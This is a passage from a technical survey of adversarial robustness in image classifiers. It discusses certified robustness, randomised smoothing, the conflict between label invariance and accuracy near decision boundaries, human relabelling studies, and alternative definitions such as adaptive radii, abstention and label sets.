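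These restrictions long kept such networks small, mostly below 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used less computation to keep the matrices orthogonal during training and trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

A certificate does not show that a label is correct. As Brau and colleagues explain, if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong nearby. It is no evidence of calibration either. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both m and L by 100, so the certified radius is unchanged while the confidence moves close to 1. (Some other certificates do bound the confidence itself.)

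Researchers summarise certificates by certified accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which they can prove that no change of size up to ε alters the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. For one small network on RobustBench, they are 32.24% and 32.64%, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

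### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier without examining its layers. It builds a new "smoothed" classifier from the original one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Let the original classifier label every copy, and predict the label with the most votes.
3. From the votes, calculate a value p that the true probability of this label under noise exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence.
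4. If p is above one half, certify the Euclidean radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The formula comes from the worst-case arrangement of labels. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. The winning label's probability falls fastest if the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case, a shift of length r lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). If p is 0.84, for example, the certified radius is about σ.

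*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for Euclidean perturbations. Smoothing is slow, and its guarantee holds only at the chosen confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies of an input all receive the same label, the certified radius is 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies it is 3.81σ, so a hundred times the computation extends the radius by only 55%.

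Converting the result to the max norm also requires a large Euclidean radius. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the usual ε of 8/255.

The vote share depends on the noise, even though it looks like a confidence. At x = 0.1 in the running example, the true probability of class 1 is 0.55, but smoothing the Bayes classifier gives class 1 about 58% of the votes with σ = 0.5 and about 98% with σ = 0.05. The certified radius is 0.1 in both cases, ignoring sampling error.

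### The case for label invariance

A classifier should give two images the same label if nobody can see the difference between them. Many adversarial examples differ imperceptibly from the original image, which is often clear. Better calibration on ambiguous inputs wouldn't correct a network that labels a clear photograph of a horse as a truck after such a change. Label invariance directly rules out this error if the network labels the original photograph correctly.

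Testing whether a classifier keeps the same label under small changes also takes less information than testing its calibration. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that developers can estimate an input's distance to the decision boundary without knowing its correct label. Developers can even test a single prediction, which is impossible for calibration.

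Label invariance also covers every perturbation within ε, so a proof of it holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Defences tested only against known attacks have a poor record. One network on RobustBench kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% under other attacks. However, the proof does not cover changes larger than ε under the chosen distance measure, such as a large rotation.

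### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues prove that label invariance is compatible with accuracy if inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart. Their proof constructs a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member.

An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2ε from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than ε, it is less than ε from its own class and more than ε from the others. The label therefore stays correct, and the natural and boundary errors are both zero.

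Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four image datasets, and these distances meet this condition, apart from a few images they set aside. The condition also holds between test images and training images with different labels. They conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the accuracy of TRADES on test images under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%.

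However, the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, while the theorem concerns the distance between classes over all possible images. Images with thousands of pixel values can be far apart even if their labels are unpredictable. Suppose someone generated 50,000 images of noise, each with 3,072 random values between 0 and 1, and labelled each one by tossing a coin. Almost certainly, every pair would be more than 0.9 apart in the max norm. The classes would look well separated, but no classifier could predict the label of a new image better than chance.

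CIFAR-10's labels are clearly predictable, since the best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of its test images correctly. The distance between its images is not evidence of this. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the related problem that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class. Giving the image the same label as its nearest neighbour would then be wrong.

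The measurements also leave out much of the ambiguity that matters near a boundary. They use one recorded label per image, so an image on which annotators split evenly counts the same as a clear one. The images that Yang and colleagues set aside included duplicates with conflicting labels, and no classifier can match both labels.

A change within ε can alter what even a clear photograph appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network. They estimate from this small study that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. In one case, people no longer called a picture of a horse a horse after the attack. Yang and colleagues' measurements can't detect such cases because they compare existing photographs only with one another, not with the altered images an attack can create between them.

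## Where the two requirements conflict

A classifier can be calibrated and label invariant at the same time, for example by giving two equally common classes a probability of 0.5 each and always predicting class 1. A conflict appears once a classifier separates the classes, because its label then has to change somewhere. The case against label invariance can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

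1. Some inputs lie within ε of the optimal boundary.
2. The correct label changes at that boundary.
3. Label invariance counts every change of label within ε as an error.
4. Therefore, label invariance counts errors against the best possible classifier.

### The running example at ε = 0.25

Suppose a classifier reports η(x) exactly and predicts class 1 whenever x is above 0. It is perfectly calibrated, and no classifier has a lower error rate. Yet a perturbation of up to 0.25 can change its label for every input between −0.25 and 0.25. The share of inputs in this band is

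Φ(−0.75) − Φ(−1.25) = 0.227 − 0.106 = 0.121,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An attacker can therefore flip the label of 12.1% of inputs.

A class 1 input counts towards the robust error if it lies below 0.25, because the classifier either already mislabels it or will after a perturbation. The robust error is Φ(−0.75), or 22.7%, made up of 15.9% natural error and 6.8% boundary error. Another 5.3% of class 1 inputs lie in the band but were mislabelled before any perturbation, so the natural error already includes them.

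The classifier is unsure about all the inputs in the band, and its confidence is highest at the edges, at 0.62. An input at 0.2 belongs to class 1 with probability 0.60, and moving it to −0.05 lowers this to 0.48. No shift of 0.25 changes η by more than about 0.12, so a user who reads the probability learns nearly the same thing before and after the attack.

Moving the boundary does not help, because the vulnerable band moves with it. With the boundary at t, the robust error is

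½ [Φ(t − 0.75) + Φ(−t − 0.75)],

which is lowest at t = 0. It is 25.3% at t = 0.5 and 31.9% at t = 1. Fewer inputs lie around 1 than around 0, so the boundary error falls to 5.8% there, but the natural error rises to 26.1%.

More complicated rules do no better. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) studied two equally common normal classes with the same variance. At any boundary of the best robust classifier, the density of one class at distance ε on one side must equal the density of the other class at distance ε on the other side. Otherwise, shifting the boundary would lower the robust error. Only the midpoint between the means meets this condition and is a minimum. Frank compares it with the constant classifiers and concludes that the Bayes classifier also has the lowest robust error if ε is at most half the distance between the means (ε ≤ 1 here).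 In this example, label invariance adds 6.8 points to the optimal classifier's error but does not favour any other classifier.

The classifier with the lowest robust error can differ from the Bayes classifier when the classes have different shapes. Frank also considers two normal classes with the same mean but different variances. Suppose both means are 0, the variance is 1 for class 1 and 4 for class 0, and the classes are equally common. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between −1.36 and 1.36. For ε = 0.25, Frank's formula gives −1.82 and 1.82 as the boundaries that minimize robust error. Using these boundaries lowers the robust error from 42.3% to 40.8% but raises the ordinary error from 33.9% to 35.3%. Between 1.36 and 1.82, the robust classifier predicts class 1 even though class 0 is more likely. If it reported η there, it would give its own predicted label a probability below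 one half.

### How many inputs lie near the optimal boundary

Whether real inputs lie within ε of the optimal boundary depends on the data. In standard image datasets, the recorded images of different classes are several times ε apart. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, object that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about labels is inevitable. They point out that annotators disagreed about more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H.

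Disagreement among annotators is only weak evidence that an image lies near the boundary. If one of 51 annotators disagrees with the rest, the majority's share is still 98%, which is far from even odds. Ambiguous inputs can also be far from the boundary. If η were 0.55 throughout a wide region, no small change could move an input from the middle of that region across the boundary.

Conversely, inputs can lie very close to the optimal boundary without being ambiguous. Richardson and Weiss derived conditions for when this happens. It rarely happens if two normal classes have the same variance in every direction and their means are far apart relative to their spread. Almost every input then keeps its classification under any change smaller than half the distance between the means, regardless of the number of dimensions.

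The result is different if one class is almost flat in some direction, like a sheet of paper, while the other fills the space around it. Inputs from the flat class lie almost exactly on the sheet, so an input slightly off it is much more likely to come from the other class. Nearly every input of the flat class is therefore close to the optimal boundary, even though its label is almost certain. On generated images of male and female faces, Richardson and Weiss could fool the optimal classifier with an average Euclidean change of 0.9 when the spread of the classes was uneven in this way, compared with 3.3 when it was even. People could hardly see changes below about 1.5.

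### What counts as the correct label

The uneven face dataset is a problem for the premise that the correct label changes at the optimal boundary. A tiny change to a male face makes "female" the better label according to the probabilities that generated the images. By that standard, the optimal classifier is correct to change its label, but a person would see the same man in both images and find the new label absurd.

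In some tasks, a perturbation cannot change the true label. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, tested classifiers on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of cell nuclei. They perturbed the measurements but kept the labels fixed, which is reasonable because falsifying a measurement does not turn a benign tumour malignant. Likewise, if someone shifts a patient's blood reading from 0.2 to −0.05, the patient is as ill as before. If that shift changes a correct prediction, the new prediction is an error.

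The classifier is still not at fault, because its only input is the reading of −0.05, which doesn't reveal the value before tampering. By Frank's result, no other rule would have a lower robust error. For tasks like this one, the boundary error measures how much harm tampering can do, and some of that harm is unavoidable.

The premise is more convincing when a perturbation changes what the classifier is supposed to recognise. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5, the correct answer becomes 5, but robust error still compares the prediction with the original label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* instead uses the altered input's own true label. Under that convention, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input.

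### Limits that apply to every classifier

The running example is one case of a general limit. Dohmatob (2020) derived lower bounds on the error of the best possible classifier under attack. These bounds depend on the geometry of the classes, not on the training method.

Zhang and Sun tried to calculate such a limit for real datasets. They treat label invariance as a kind of blurring, in which each example spreads its label evenly over its ball. They prove that this blurring, which makes the classes overlap more, never lowers the Bayes error. On two synthetic datasets with ε = 0.15, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%.

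Blurring models a random perturbation, but an attacker chooses the worst one. In the running example, blurring with ε = 0.25 raises the Bayes error only from 15.9% to 16.1%, far below the robust error of 22.7%. Zhang and Sun therefore also count every input within ε of the blurred data's optimal boundary as an error, which gives 22.9%. The Bayes classifier's robust error is slightly lower than this, so their formula is an approximation, not a strict lower limit.

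For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the formula gives a maximum robust accuracy of 67.49%. Zhang and Sun compare this with the best certified accuracy, which had reached 62.84% by 2023, and suggest that label uncertainty explains the slow progress. But the limit is meant to apply to all classifiers, certified or not, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps an accuracy of 73.71% under attack at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy should be at least as high at ε = 2/255, where the perturbations are smaller, so the 67.49% limit is too low unless the attacks missed many weaknesses.

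The likely cause is that Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation to estimate the distribution of images. This method places a small bump of probability around every sample and adds the bumps together. It works well for two-dimensional data but is unreliable for images with 3,072 values.

Zhang and Sun also examine a stricter requirement, under which a classifier must be right about every label that could occur anywhere in the ball. No classifier can meet it at an ambiguous input, because the same input can occur with different labels. In the running example, η is never exactly 0 or 1, so every classifier would fail everywhere. On one synthetic dataset, certified accuracy under this requirement fell from 84.24% to practically zero.

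Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, study a looser requirement. They call an input probabilistically robust if at most a fraction κ of its neighbours in the ball receive a different label. They prove that the best rule gives each input the label that most of its neighbours receive, and that the highest possible accuracy rises with κ. In the running example, κ = 0.1 narrows the vulnerable band to inputs between −0.20 and 0.20 and lowers the robust error from 22.7% to 21.2%.

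The same tolerance has a far larger effect in high dimensions. Nearly all the volume of a 3,072-dimensional Euclidean ball lies close to any hyperplane through its centre. If the boundary is flat, an input needs to be only about 0.023ε away from it for 90% of its neighbours to share its label. The requirement then hardly conflicts with accuracy, but it gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare point with a different label.

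### The cost of having a boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang relate the penalty directly to the inputs near a classifier's boundary. Let B be the fraction of inputs whose label some perturbation within ε can change, and let the excess error be the classifier's ordinary error minus the Bayes error. For every classifier and every distribution with two classes,

½ (excess error + B) ≤ robust error − Bayes error ≤ excess error + B.

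The proof proceeds one input at a time. If a perturbation can flip the label, the attacker can always cause an error, so the robust error at that input is 1. The Bayes error there is between 0 and ½, so the robust error exceeds it by at least ½ and at most 1. If no perturbation can flip the label, the robust error is the ordinary error. Averaging over all inputs gives the two bounds.

For the optimal classifier in the running example, the excess error is 0 and B is 12.1%, so the difference must lie between 6.05% and 12.1%. The actual value is 6.8%, near the bottom of this range, because the inputs in the band are ambiguous and the classifier would have mislabelled nearly half of them anyway. A clear input next to the boundary adds up to twice as much to the penalty as an ambiguous one.

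Zhang, Peng and Yang then ask how fast the unavoidable penalty grows with ε. They assume that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube and that η is smooth to a degree β, where β = 1 means that η changes at most in proportion to distance. They also assume that the share of inputs with η within t of ½ is at most proportional to t^α. A small α allows many ambiguous inputs. In the worst case, if αβ is less than 1, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to

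ε^(β(1 + α)/(β + 1)).

If αβ is greater than 1, the penalty is proportional to ε. With β = 1 and α = ½, it is proportional to ε^0.75, so halving ε removes only about 40% of the penalty.

The conflict is worst for distributions with many small regions where the more likely label differs from the one around them. A classifier can either give such a region the surrounding label and make ordinary errors inside it, or give the region its own label and let an attacker flip predictions for inputs near its edges. More training data does not remove this tradeoff, because it exists even when the distribution is known exactly.

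With a finite sample, the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one can also differ. Zhang, Peng and Yang give a one-dimensional example with n training inputs, β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 1/√n. The lowest achievable penalty is proportional to n^(−3/8), or to n^(−1/3) if the classifier must also learn the ordinary task as fast as possible. Ignoring constants, these differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million inputs. These rates describe the hardest distributions that meet the assumptions, so they don't indicate how large the penalty is for photographs.

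### Digits that people relabel

Human judgments are a more direct test of whether small changes can alter the correct label. An invariance adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that its true label changes but the classifier's prediction does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made such examples from MNIST digits.

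*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* argues that no choice of ε, the size of change a classifier must ignore, can be right if the distance measure doesn't match human perception. For example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can have the same Euclidean size as random noise that nobody notices. Let ε* be the smallest change that gives an input a different true label, and suppose that some harmless change is larger than ε*. If ε is below ε*, a classifier can meet the requirement and still be fooled by the harmless change. If ε is above ε*, the classifier has to ignore a real change of class. Finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as the classification task, because one could then label every input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

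For each digit, Tramèr and colleagues searched the training set for the closest image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved every pixel of the original towards that image by at most ε, without consulting any classifier. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results along with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

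| Largest pixel change | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The unaltered digits were easy, with all evaluators giving the same label to 98 of 100.

The researchers tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 on these images. On the 100 automated examples, the network gave the digit's original label 96% of the time. Its output matched the people's labels on 63% of them, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that now show a different digit.

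Ordinary training caused fewer of these errors. On automatically generated examples with ε = 0.3 that people labeled differently from the originals, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, compared with 0% for a network adversarially trained at that radius. Only 21 images met this condition, so each image accounts for almost 5 percentage points. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of radii, the labels from those trained at larger radii matched people's less often, and even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

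Such networks can still have high test accuracy because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits. In this dataset, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 even after changes of 0.4, although it is of little use for identifying digits in general. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks' labels match people's labels more often, but the networks trained for large ε still did worse than the ordinary network.

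An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), shows that ignoring some input coordinates can cause both kinds of failure. Its example uses points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre using all but 10 of the coordinates, and it is almost 100% accurate on random points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly places it on the inner sphere. The attacker can also use the ignored coordinates to push a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, and the classifier will still place it on the inner sphere. A test of label invariance would detect only the first error.

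The MNIST results depend on a very large ε of 0.4. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so at 0.4 an attacker can remove most of the contrast. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is less than a tenth of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changes of 25/255, about three times that radius, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images.

### How many adversarial examples the argument excuses

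The conflict disappears if the classes are at least 2ε apart, but networks are vulnerable in this situation too. In the 15 datasets where Richardson and Weiss evened out the spread of the classes, the optimal classifier was robust and nearly 100% accurate, so neither ambiguity nor a nearby optimal boundary could explain why the networks they trained were vulnerable. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust network at only one of the settings they tried, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

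The same pattern appeared on real photographs of faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Small changes fooled the networks and the support vector machines limited to flat boundaries, but not the support vector machines that can learn curved ones. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker because the machines with curved boundaries were on average 7% less accurate than the networks, so their robustness may have required some loss of accuracy.

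*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) reports another failure that ambiguity can't explain. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted the kind of perturbation used in its training, but other imperceptible changes made it misclassify more than 95% of images. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, copying the label of the nearest training image gives high accuracy under attack as the training set grows without limit.

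Bartoldson and colleagues provide the best estimate of how many successful attacks change the correct label. Their network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack. On average, people were 25% less accurate on these attacked images than on the originals, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The researchers used the participants' answers and GPT-4's to judge that the original label no longer fitted 727 of the attacked images. Some had become unrecognisable, and in others the attack had added an object from a different class.

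These 727 images make up 28% of the network's 2,629 errors under attack. About 630 of those errors occurred even without a perturbation, so the images could make up as much as 36% of the labels that the attack flipped. By this argument, roughly a third of the successful attacks on one of the most robust networks available are excusable, and the other two thirds are still faults.

The excusable share of errors is probably close to zero for ordinary networks. Attacks at the usual radius fool them on practically every CIFAR-10 image, mostly with changes that people cannot see. In Kindermans and Staats's experiment with curve drawings, pixel attacks caused errors at almost every distance from the true boundary. The excusable share should rise as networks improve, because better training can remove only the other errors, and it is 100% for the optimal classifier in the running example.

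Even when a classifier is right to change an input's label, it should not be highly confident in the new one. In the running example, the optimal classifier is never more than 62% confident about an input whose label an attacker can flip. If an attack makes a photograph ambiguous and a network then assigns it to a new class with 97% confidence, that confidence is a mistake.

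## Definitions of robustness that allow labels to change near the boundary

Under label invariance, every change of label within ε is an error, even where the best possible classifier would also change its label. Researchers have proposed several alternative definitions that allow some of these changes. Depending on the definition, the label may change if the classes lie close together at that point, if the classifier abstains, if people would also change their answer, or if the classifier's confidence is low.

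### A radius that adapts to the data

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, first ask when a fixed radius does no harm. Their margin rate, M(r), is the share of inputs within distance r of the Bayes classifier's boundary. In the running example, M(0.25) is 12.1%.

They prove that if M(r) is at most α, the Bayes classifier's robust error at radius r is within α of the lowest possible. This follows from Zhang, Peng and Yang's bounds, because the Bayes classifier's robust error is then at most α above the Bayes error, and no classifier's robust error can be below the Bayes error. The classifier with the lowest robust error therefore also has an ordinary error within α of the Bayes error. In the running example, a tolerance of 1% allows a radius of only about 0.02.

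Two classifiers can have similar errors and still disagree on many inputs. In Chowdhury and Urner's example, inputs are spread evenly over two side-by-side rectangles, each two units high, with a wide gap between them. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.51 in the upper half of both rectangles and 0.49 in the lower half. The Bayes classifier separates upper from lower and has an error of 49%. Perturbations of up to 0.05 can change its prediction on 5% of inputs, which raises its robust error to 51.6%. A classifier that separates the left rectangle from the right has a robust error of only 50%, because these perturbations can't cross the gap. It disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs, but its accuracy is only one percentage point lower because the two classes are almost equally likely at every input.

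If each input has only one possible label, the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction α of inputs. But a radius slightly too large for the data can still make them disagree on many inputs. Suppose two equally common inputs are 1 apart, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. Below a radius of 0.5, a classifier can be robustly correct on both inputs. Just above 0.5, it can be robustly correct on only one, so the lowest robust error jumps from 0 to 50%. A classifier that gives both inputs the same label achieves this error. Above a radius of 1, any classifier that gives the inputs different labels has a robust error of 100%, so a learning method that converges to the lowest robust error would end up wrong on half the inputs, however much data it had.

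A radius that is safe everywhere can be too small in most places. Suppose two inputs with different labels are 0.2 apart in one region, and another such pair is 1.1 apart elsewhere. A radius of 0.1 works for the close pair, but it allows a boundary as close as 0.1 to one input in the distant pair, where the boundary could be 0.55 from both.

Chowdhury and Urner therefore let the radius vary with x. Under their adaptive robust loss, a classifier must label x correctly and keep that label throughout the largest ball around x in which the Bayes classifier's label is constant. In the running example, this ball has radius 0.1 at x = 0.1 and radius 2 at x = 2. The Bayes classifier's label is constant in each ball by definition, so its adaptive loss equals its ordinary error, and robustness no longer conflicts with accuracy.

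Taken literally, though, the definition heavily penalizes small errors in the boundary's position. Suppose a model's boundary is at 0.01 instead of 0. For practically every positive x, the required ball reaches down to 0 and so includes points below 0.01, which the model labels differently from x. The model's adaptive loss is about 58%, compared with 15.9% for the Bayes classifier, although the two have almost the same accuracy.

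*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) avoids this problem by using regions of a different shape. Its ideal is the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, which agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur and gives any other point the label of the nearest point where data occur. A classifier must keep its label for x at every point that is closer to x than to any input for which the other label is at least as likely. At x = 2 in the running example, this region contains everything above 1. With these regions, the model with its boundary at 0.01 fails only for inputs between 0 and 0.02, and its robust error is 16.1%.

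Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their ideal classifier loses no accuracy under this requirement, and that no classifier can match its accuracy while having larger regions around every input. The requirement does not protect inputs where η is exactly one half, because both labels are equally good there.

They also show that the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels an input by a vote among the k closest of n training examples, approaches this classifier if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. If k grows only as fast as log n, the rule can still reach the Bayes classifier's accuracy, but it fails to become robust in an example with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x. k must grow faster than log n because the chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with k, but there are roughly n different neighbourhoods, and a single wrong vote inside a region violates the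 robustness requirement.

Both definitions depend on the Bayes classifier, which nobody knows for real data. Chowdhury and Urner instead use the distance from each training example to the nearest one with a different label. The classifier must keep the same label throughout a ball around the example whose radius is a fraction c of that distance. If c is at most ½, balls around examples with different labels don't overlap. For training, they add random points from each ball to the data and give them the label of the example at its center.

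They tested this on small networks. On one artificial dataset of wavy lines, the added points reduced ordinary error from 10.4% to 3.8% and adaptive loss from 28.8% to 14.0%. Results on six small real datasets were less consistent. On the heart disease dataset, ordinary error fell from 16.3% to 14.0%, but adaptive loss rose from 34.7% to 36.0%.

The substitute fails when labels are ambiguous. At x = 2 in the running example, about 2% of inputs belong to class 0, so a large enough sample will contain a class 0 point very close to x = 2. As the sample grows, the distance from any point to the nearest point with a different label shrinks towards zero, and so does the required radius. Chowdhury and Urner's guarantee for this method covers only nearest-neighbour classification with unambiguous labels.

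Even when η is known, an adaptive radius can be too lenient. On Richardson and Weiss's uneven face datasets, the permitted radius would be tiny for faces that anyone could classify. An adaptive radius also doesn't limit confidence, so the overconfident model with a logit lead of 200x satisfies both definitions because it has the same boundary as the Bayes classifier.

### A zone without labels

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let a classifier abstain between classes. They call it globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. Regions with different labels are then at least ε apart. A classifier that uses several labels can meet this requirement at every possible input, which is not true of label invariance.

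Their networks, called GloRo Nets, treat abstention as an extra class with its own logit. Let j be the predicted class, z_i the logit for class i, and K_i a bound on how much that logit can change per unit of distance. The logit for abstention is

z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [z_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε].

This is the highest score another class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after a change within ε. If z_j is still higher, no such change can alter the label. Otherwise the network abstains. Using ε/2 in this formula makes the network globally robust for ε, because two inputs with different labels must each be more than ε/2 from the boundary.

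In the running example, a network with logits x and −x has K = 1 for both classes. For ε = 0.25, it abstains when x is within 0.125 of the boundary, which covers about 6% of inputs. These inputs are ambiguous, since the likelier class has a probability of at most 0.56 there. But the network with a lead of 200x abstains on the same inputs, because the bounds grow with the logits, so abstention depends only on distance from the boundary. If η were 0.55 across a wide region, a GloRo Net would still give a label in the middle of it.

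Training does not teach the network to recognise ambiguity either. Abstention is never the correct answer for a training example, so training penalises it on ambiguous examples as well as clear ones. Without this penalty, the network could become globally robust by always abstaining, but it would then be useless.

Leino and colleagues' GloRo Net certified correct labels for 58.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), 7 percentage points more than the best earlier method of the same kind. The underlying network labelled 77.0% of the images correctly, so for nearly one image in five the label was correct but the GloRo Net did not certify it. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomised smoothing, which certified 64.2%. Larger networks have since improved on such results, and Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3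 points over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at the same radius.

The guarantee depends on the bounds K_i being valid. Leino and colleagues estimate them with an iterative calculation that must run until it converges, but they stop it early during training to save time. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that this method does not guarantee a valid bound, and replaces it after training with a calculation that has been proven correct.

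### Sets of labels

If a satellite photograph shows a road beside a river, both "highway" and "river" are reasonable labels, and a classifier that abstains loses this information. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let the classifier return a small set of labels instead.

Leino and Fredrikson define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires that, for at least one k up to K, the set of the k highest-scoring labels stay the same under every change within ε. The classifier can then return one label where that is safe and a larger set elsewhere. They let k vary because a fixed k is sometimes stricter than label invariance. If one class is far ahead and two others are nearly tied for second place, the top label is safe but the top two can change.

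Relaxed top-K robustness allows any classes to share a set. Affinity robustness limits the sets to groups that the developer approves in advance, such as types of farmland. Leino and Fredrikson compared both with ordinary GloRo Nets at a Euclidean radius of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100's classes come in 20 groups of five:

| Dataset and requirement | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
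|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, single label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT, any set of up to 3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT, sets may add highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT, farmland types may also share a set | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100, single label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, any set of up to 5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100, sets within one group | 32.3% | 59.9% |

The improvement comes partly from an easier test, because a set counts as correct if it contains the recorded label. But the sets often match real ambiguity in the images. The single-label network abstained on 39% of the highway images, and the network that could return up to three labels certified 72% of those. Many of these images showed a road through fields or near houses, and the certified sets included "annual crop" or "residential buildings". On CIFAR-100, 78% of the certified sets contained only labels from one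 of the dataset's groups, although nobody had given the network those groups.

A set of labels doesn't include their probabilities. "Highway or river" could mean even odds or 95 to 5, and a user who must choose between them needs to know which. With only two classes, returning sets adds nothing to abstention, because a set with both labels is always stable but gives no information.

### Agreement with human judgement

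Another proposal is that a classifier's label should change exactly when a person's judgement would. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) argues that this is what people mean by a robust classifier. A computer can search for inputs that raise a network's loss, but it can't check whether the result is an adversarial example, because that depends on whether the image still looks the same to people. Under this standard, a classifier fails if it changes its label when people don't change theirs, or keeps its label when people do. Inputs that cause the second kind of failure are called invariance adversarial examples.

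Davis sees signs that adversarial training brings the two kinds of judgement closer together. The strongest evidence in the essay is an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used networks to design small changes to photographs of animals, then showed 119 people the altered photographs for a fifth of a second each. For each photograph, participants chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

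Gaziv and colleagues tested how people categorize images after changes with a Euclidean size of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of size 30 do not affect what people see. Changes designed with an ordinary network also had hardly any effect on people. But when the researchers used a network adversarially trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When they designed the changes to produce a category chosen in advance, people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, with the same limit on size, had no such effect.

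So the adversarially trained network, unlike the ordinary one, had learned something about where human judgements change. The match was incomplete, because changes had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a second network of the same type. Changes between those two sizes alter the network's label but not people's, which is an error by this standard. The experiment tested only changes that networks had found, so it can't show how often people would change their minds in directions that don't affect the networks' labels.

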